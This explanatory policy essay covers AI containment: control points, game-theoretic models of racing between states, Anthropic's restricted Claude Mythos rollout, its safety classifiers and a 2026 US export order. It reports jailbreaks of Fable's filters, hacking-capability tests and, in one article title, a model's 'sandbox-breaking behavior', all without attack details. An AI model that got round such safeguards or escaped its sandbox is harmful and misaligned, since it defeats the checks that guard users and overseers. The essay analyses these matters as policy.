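# Containing powerful AI without stifling innovation: restraint, national interests and universal values

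## What containing AI means and what it can cost

AI containment is the effort to limit who can build, obtain or use a dangerous AI capability, or how fast that capability develops. Governments pursue it through export licences, laws and negotiations with other states, and AI developers by choosing whom they serve and what they publish. Most of these capabilities belong to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The usual fear is proliferation, in which a capability that one company has today reaches many more developers, states and users through release, copying, theft or independent work. But containment also shuts out many people who would have used the technology well.

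The usage comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar. In *From the Page*, an excerpt his publisher put online, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as an "overarching ability" to keep technologies under control, restrict them and, where necessary, shut them down, however far their development has gone. He thinks this is needed because inventors quickly lose control of their inventions. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but most buyers just wanted music. The book also warns against too much control. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes its line that overreach "is a fast track to dystopia". A review in the US Air Force journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *The Coming Wave*, found the threat overstated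 and the proposed remedies doubtful.

Suleyman's company, Microsoft AI, has since used the word more broadly. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* applies it to a self-improving AI system itself and describes containing that system as work that never ends. Confining a system in a test environment is a different task from limiting who gets its abilities, and is better called "isolation".

### Five points of control

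A capability passes through several hands between the chip factory and the user. A government or a company can step in at five points.

1. **Chips.** Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, which few firms can make. A state that controls their sale, as the United States does with sales to China, can slow a rival's work on the capability for as long as the rival lacks another supply.
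2. **Model weights.** Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it. A developer can guard the weights or publish them. Nobody can recall them after publication.
3. **Access to hosted models.** When the weights stay on the developer's servers, users send in requests and the developer decides whose requests to answer. Anthropic took this course in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, which it offered only to selected organisations.
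4. **Conditions on use.** Contracts and laws can limit what a user with access may do. So can safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, defeats this kind of limit.
5. **The pace of development.** A developer can postpone a training run or a release, and governments can agree on a slowdown or impose one. The delay gives defenders time, provided that competitors slow down as well or are far enough behind.

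Limits early in the chain, such as denying a laboratory chips, prevent harmless uses of a model as well as dangerous ones, because the model is never trained. A narrower limit, such as a classifier that blocks requests for attack code, still allows translation and tax advice. Narrow limits are usually easier to get around, though, because the model still has the dangerous ability.

### One skill, two uses

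Many dangerous AI capabilities are harder to contain because they are dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves beneficial and harmful purposes. In cybersecurity, for example, a model might read a web server's code and find that an overlong password overwrites part of the machine's memory. The server's maintainers need that finding to fix the flaw, and an attacker could use it to break in. Both can send the same request and get the same answer, word for word. When they do, a filter has to block both or allow both. One option is to give defenders access first, so that they can repair their systems before the skill spreads.

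Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that models like Mythos are both weapons and the next big thing in business software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, compares such models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on arms and dual-use goods. An inspector can measure a laser's power against a threshold in a licence, but a model's skill at hacking grows largely out of its skill at ordinary programming, so it is hard to restrict one without affecting the other.

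### Three things called innovation

The Congressional Research Service describes the balance between innovation and safety as a central tension in US debates on AI. "Innovation" in these debates can mean at least three things. Invention is the creation of new techniques and better models. Diffusion is their spread through the economy, as hospitals, banks and small firms learn to use them. Entry is the arrival of new firms that compete with established ones.

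A rule can damage one part of innovation and spare another. A month of testing before release delays a new model, but a hospital can keep using last year's. A ban on foreign customers leaves the laboratory's research almost untouched but stops its models from spreading abroad. A ban on publishing weights may not harm a large developer but may deprive a start-up of the model it planned to build its product on.

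Ball moves between these senses in a single article. He defines "victory" in the AI race as diffusion, meaning that AI spreads rapidly and raises firms' productivity throughout the economy. His case against nationalising the AI companies is mainly about invention. A government project might lose access to private capital and to foreign researchers, who by his figure make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories. He also opposes a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, because no single body could handle so wide a range of risks and because both the industry and its opponents would pressure it. Licensing would probably also discourage new firms from entering, since an application costs a small firm about as much as a large one and the small firm has less revenue to pay for it.

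### Whose interests, whose values

A national interest is what a government considers good for its state's security, economy and citizens. The foreword to Roskin (1994), a study for the US Army War College, lists the usual national interests as physical survival, economic prosperity and political sovereignty, and derives them from values the nation prizes, such as liberty. Interests and values can still conflict when a policy serves the state's interests by means that its people would reject.

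In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman suppose that the United States wins a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, and gains a decisive military advantage. The few people who controlled the system would then hold a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States, and a coup would become far more likely to succeed. The country would be safe from its rivals but might lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect.

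Governments also appeal to values that reach beyond their borders, which they call universal in two senses. A value is universal in the factual sense if everyone holds it. *Trust and Cooperation* reports some evidence that such values exist. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and dividing things fairly. They almost always found the behaviour mentioned, and always in positive terms. But one of the seven is loyalty to one's group, so a value that nearly everyone holds can be a reason to put one's own country first.

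In the normative sense, a universal value binds everyone, including people who do not hold it. The economist Amartya Sen defends a claim close to this in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999). He argues that if a universal value needed everyone's consent, there might be none, since someone has objected even to motherhood. People anywhere need only have reason to see the value as valuable. Gandhi argued for non-violence even though he knew that people were violent. The distinction between factual and normative claims matters when a government says that its AI policy protects universal values. Counting the countries that agree would test the factual claim, but the normative claim needs an argument, which a state cannot refute merely by dissenting.

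Restricting AI can serve both the national interest and everyone's. New Lines Institute's *The Relevance of Universal Values to a Nation's Soft Power* argues that people feel loyalty to several communities at once, in widening circles, so the national interest can include some universal values. A country that withholds a tool for breaking into banks, for example, protects its own banks and everyone else's. But an export ban that only holds back a competitor's industry serves the country that imposes it, while the rest of the world loses the technology's benefits. A state that stops its own dangerous research while a rival carries on removes one source of accidents for the world but may greatly weaken its own position.

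Katzke and Futerman illustrate the conflict with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead, and it regards Chinese control and a Chinese accident as equally fatal to itself. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because it prefers a 10 percent risk to a 20 percent one. But if China also has a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe for humanity from 10 percent to 2 percent.

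### A game between two states

A simple game shows when a state would hold back without being forced to. Two states each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead, both bear the expense, and each gets 2. Each state that races also lowers both states' scores by *c*, the expected harm from accidents. The table shows what a state gets for each choice.

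| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 − *c* |
| Race | 4 − *c* | 2 − 2*c* |

A state that switches from restraint to racing gains (4 − *c*) − 3 in the left column and (2 − 2*c*) − (1 − *c*) in the right, both of which equal 1 − *c*. So whatever the other state does, a state does better by racing if *c* is below 1 and by restraint if *c* is above 1.

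| | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | racer 3.5, other 0.5 | racer 2.5, other −0.5 |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

At 0.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, but they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. At 1.5 restraint is in each state's own interest, so they need no treaty.

Neither state knows the true *c*, so each acts on its own estimate. Suppose one government estimates *c* at 0.5 and the other at 1.5, and the true value is 1.5. The less worried government races, expecting a payoff of 3.5 but getting 2.5, while the more worried one restrains itself and gets −0.5. The less worried government's choice sets the level of danger for both. Credible evidence about the danger, if both sides believe it, can therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

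In making this decision, each state ignores the harm to the other. Someone who cared equally about both countries would add the two payoffs together. The total is 6 if both show restraint, 5 − 2*c* if one races alone, and 4 − 4*c* if both race, so mutual restraint is best at any *c*, even zero. When *c* is between 0 and 1, racing is in each state's national interest but against the common interest.

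Game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) analyzes a similar game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, where the players are deciding whether to race to build AI systems that design their own successors. Racing gains a player 1, gives the other player nothing, and adds a risk *r* to both. He finds a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4 and self-interested restraint at *r* = 3/2. But at *r* = 1/4, both players prefer that both race, because his racers do not reduce each other's gains as rival states do here.

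Conitzer then drops the assumption that risks add up. The technology may be either catastrophic or harmless no matter who builds it, in which case a second racer adds no danger. He compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles anyway, the other can't save the house by abstaining. In the two-state case, both states now lose *c* only once, whether one races or both do. When *c* is 1.5, mutual restraint still gives each state 3, against 2.5 for racing alone, but a state whose rival races now gets 0.5 by joining in and −0.5 by abstaining. Each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/*c*, which is two-thirds when *c* is 1.5 and one-third when *c* is 3.

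Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They assign a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back alone. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is only a little over 11 percent confident that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which assume that a race would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. A government that rejects this assumption can be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

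The two-state game also leaves out verification, the means of checking what the other side is doing. Inspections that prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to make arms control fail for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, which with present methods would need data centres too large to hide. They concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, could change that.

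Having more than two players would make matters worse in one way, because a single government or company with a low estimate of *c* is enough to start a race, and a larger group is more likely to include such a player. *To regulate or not* (2019) extends a related model to many teams and varies whether a disaster hurts only the reckless team or the careful ones as well. Whom the disaster hurt made little difference to behaviour, especially when the prize was close.

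The game also doesn't allow for unequal leads, which have been studied in an experiment with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move carried a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Unsafe moves were no less common under the 90 percent ceiling than under the 60 percent one. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the risk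 in their game fell only on the player who took it. If governments behave like the participants, a rival's latest move may influence them as much as any estimate of the danger.

### Five questions for any case

A chip embargo and a withheld model have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

- What did the measure contain: a capability, a particular model, a group of users, or the speed of development?
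- Who decided, and did the people affected have any say?
- Whom did it shut out, and did the line follow the danger or the passport?
- What did it cost, in invention, diffusion, entry or anything else, and who paid?
- Did it hold, and if so, for how long?

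## Claude Mythos: a developer limits access to its own model

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model's skill at programming had also made it very good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting the flaw.

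Anthropic expected rival developers, some of them less careful, to build equally capable models soon, so it gave the model to people who could repair software before attackers had a similar one. Its programme for this, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through Anthropic or a large cloud provider and never held its weights, an arrangement usually called restricted access.

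### Evidence of danger

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, leaves open whether Anthropic restricted access out of extreme caution or as "ingenious marketing". Tests by outsiders are better evidence of the model's dangers than Anthropic's announcement.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two sets of trials. The first used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

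Each puzzle tests a single skill, though, and a real break-in needs dozens of steps in a row. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to get through 32 steps, from scouting to full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

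The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended systems once inside, but couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete their second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

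A month later the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, according to results quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). In February the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that trend by a wide margin, though it is unclear whether the trend has changed or this was a one-time jump.

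In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos on several tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes the apparent tie to some tests having used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April, and to others being too easy for both models to show a gap.

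The evidence that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws on the public record across 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

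So the danger was real, but the announcement's claims about exploiting flaws were better supported than its claims about finding them. Public models already find flaws well, but defenders still lose something when a developer withholds a model that can also exploit them. A working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real, so nobody has to check it separately. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raised so few false alarms.

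### What the defenders found and fixed

Nearly all the figures on benefits come from Anthropic or its partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla judged that the model equalled elite security researchers but had found no new classes of flaw.

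Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many companies reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws in them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had rated them.

Repair went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, but it could count only 75, about one in seven, as patched. The number is low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that period still lay ahead. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Even when a model finds flaws in minutes, defenders benefit from an early start only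 as fast as people can fix those flaws.

By October Anthropic was reporting a far higher count of at least 129,000 verified flaws, which partners had found between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the figure comes from 33 reports by only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is higher. The number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of safety than the number found. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it began offering open-source projects free regular scans.

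### Who got in and who waited

The first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Where a partner is based matters less if it makes widely used software, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in every country get the patch. But much of a bank's software is its own, so a repair at JPMorgan Chase does not protect a bank in Frankfurt.

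The sharpest complaints came from European banking. On 21 April, when several US banks already had the model, the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for all relevant institutions to get it "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer made a security argument in it-daily's *Banks worried*, saying that banks without the model cannot test which of their weaknesses it would find. He called for an official European request. According to The Next Web, the European Central Bank questioned lenders about their preparations. Its president, Christine Lagarde, described Anthropic as responsible but warned of what the model could do in the wrong hands.

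The answers reached Europe indirectly. The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) attributed the plan to unnamed people. In a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail (2026), one source expected access within days, while another said it would take days or weeks because Anthropic had to check that the rollout would be secure. Four weeks after Nagel's speech, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that the banks still had no access. By then, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. Banks can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but they still have to find the vulnerabilities in their own systems.

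Start Magazine's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that access extended beyond the United States to Japan, while Europe remained excluded. Anthropic had reason to expand access slowly, since each new user adds another way for the model to reach people who would misuse it. But it had also described the project partly in national terms, writing in the launch post that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A European bank could reasonably wonder whether it was waiting because of security checks or because Anthropic had put other allies first.

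On 2 June the programme took in about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) sets the test for entry as whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test is based on potential harm rather than nationality, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic applied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new partners. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them, which is at most one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

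A test based on size favoured large infrastructure, so a small security company or a volunteer maintaining one widely used library had less chance of becoming a partner. Open-source maintainers could, however, apply for access through a separate programme. Others benefited indirectly, through patches or through reports from Anthropic's own scans.

### One model, two products

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic took a different approach and released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Models read and write in word fragments called tokens. For either product, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens the model read and $50 for every million it wrote, which was under half of what Mythos Preview had cost.

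Safety classifiers distinguish Fable from Mythos. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable and the user is notified. The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers and so acquires part of its ability. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions switched to the older model. Anthropic said Fable performed as well as Mythos in the rest. At first, however, most biology requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give a small number of life scientists the model without the biology filter but with the cybersecurity filter.

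After withholding a whole model in April, Anthropic withheld only certain uses in June, so it had to rely on the filter. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It hopes to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can catch users before they succeed, so it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

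Three days after the release, a US export order led Anthropic to take both products offline. Their return in stages created another division among defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was about to return for users worldwide on 30 June, and some US organisations already had Mythos 5 again with the government's approval. The remaining partners, American and foreign, had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

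### The price of a safety margin

A classifier estimates how dangerous a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of wrongly blocked requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers who disguise their requests, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter tends to unlock something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

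Making a classifier stricter can block more harmless requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the looser setting, the classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. At the stricter setting, it catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 5 percent.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Change |
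|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 | +39,960 |

The stricter setting cuts the number of harmful answers by four-fifths, but it blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. It makes sense only if an average harmful answer does more than 999 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked request. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with an attack on a hospital, but much less clear when it is for a crude password-guesser.

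The ratio also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the same change would stop 4 more of them and block 39,996 more harmless ones, or 9,999 for each harmful one stopped. The classifier would be as accurate as before, but a larger share of its new blocks would be mistakes.

When Fable's filter flags a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so each mistake does less harm. But someone drafting contracts may never trigger the filter, while a programmer who works on login systems, and so helps make software safer, may trigger it every day. The June dispute made this worse for a while. To get Fable back online, Anthropic added a classifier that it said flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

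Moving the blocking point reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims about 85 percent fewer switches to the older model on biology questions. The next large improvement came with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the company's figures of about 55 percent fewer blocks than in version 5.1, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic, which measured both the blocks and the robustness itself, says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no safety and came from a filter that was still crude.

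### Who should choose the defenders

Even with a good filter, someone has to decide who may work without it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies have gained power by helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs its own trusted-access programme for its most cyber-capable models, so a firm that Anthropic turns down can apply there. But OpenAI is also a private company, and the firm could not appeal either company's decision to a public body.

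Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells the model to the organisations it selects, and some of them, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products to others. Competitors without the model must compete with them using weaker tools. But the developer knows the model best and could set up a programme before any legislature had discussed one. Waiting for a fairer process in April would have left the flaws in place. This justifies an emergency measure, but the justification weakens with every month the measure stays in force. Anthropic suggested in its launch post that an independent body might eventually run such work.

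In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) made the company's scheme more open by replacing the invitation list with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software. Smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test, and is not open to individuals. Specialized Access is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like. Existing Glasswing partners moved to this level. Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government, so a foreign power company that applies needs the approval of an American firm that has consulted the American state.

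Anthropic tested how much the access levels differ by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack tasks, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports the results. For an ordinary user, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and the model completed 34, which is about its success rate without safeguards. Some blocks remain at that level, such as on deploying ransomware, but for tasks like these, protection depends on Anthropic choosing the right customers.

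Critics of restricted access object that outsiders get in even when the developer chooses its customers well. The risk grows with the number of partners, because each has employees and contractors whose logins an outsider could borrow or steal. Unauthorized access of this kind does less lasting damage than the theft of weights, because Anthropic can close an account. Anthropic can also use stored traffic to help it notice misuse, though only after the misuse has begun.

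Another approach is to give people the model's results without access to the model. In August 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 scans to business customers on its Enterprise plan (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). A customer submits its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it can't prompt the model directly and so can't ask it for an attack. Anthropic can therefore offer the scans to far more organisations than it could safely give the model to, and it doesn't have to vet each one as closely. The scans don't help a team that needs to simulate an attack on its own network.

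In November Anthropic still kept its strongest version off the open market. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same two-product design and a lower price of $8 and $40 per million tokens. The restriction on the model has lasted, but it could not stop others from developing the same skill. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight developers may follow after a further lag. On one test of multistage attacks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 percent. Each laboratory's score comes from different tasks, so their closeness only weakly suggests that the gap has closed.

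Defenders have not finished using their head start either. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs there as version 5.1 had.

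## The June 2026 export order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The department sent the order in a private letter, about a day after another firm had complained. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order stayed fully or partly in force for 18 days. Anthropic had chosen in April who could use its strongest model, but in June the government overruled the company.

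### From complaint to shutdown and back

The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

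Accounts of those hours conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. The two sides had some contact beforehand, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow.

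Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, describes the letter from a copy Reuters saw. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. The ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

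Within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on the Monday. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the list had over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

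This jailbreak was an odd reason to take Mythos offline. Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters, but Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity filters on Mythos for the vetted defenders who used it, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. The order also took away a tool they were using to find flaws. A fear that foreign spies would reach Mythos through one of its users might explain the ban, but officials have not publicly argued this in any detail.

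The end of the order came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had sued the government over the order, lists three commitments in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. Commerce also "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter", and Lutnick set no criteria for a new ban or procedure for an appeal.

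### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. GPT-5.5 and Kimi stayed online throughout June. If Anthropic's tests are sound, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models despite the order.

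Sacks described the jailbreak very differently, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could reproduce what Amazon had found, but it does not fully rebut Sacks's claim. An attacker with more time might have used the same technique to get more out of Fable, which was more capable. Anthropic says the technique reached only routine defensive work, which its filter blocked as a precaution. But the company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and the attack code appeared later, in its 30 June account.

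Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique. The company reports that it succeeds in over 99 percent of cases but causes extra false alarms in ordinary coding. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable would resist a different one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, which would be awkward for the department. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and the public learned of the praise from Anthropic, the company that received it.

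Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may therefore have assessed the danger before the order as well as the repair after it, but no assessment from before the order is publicly available to compare with Anthropic's tests.

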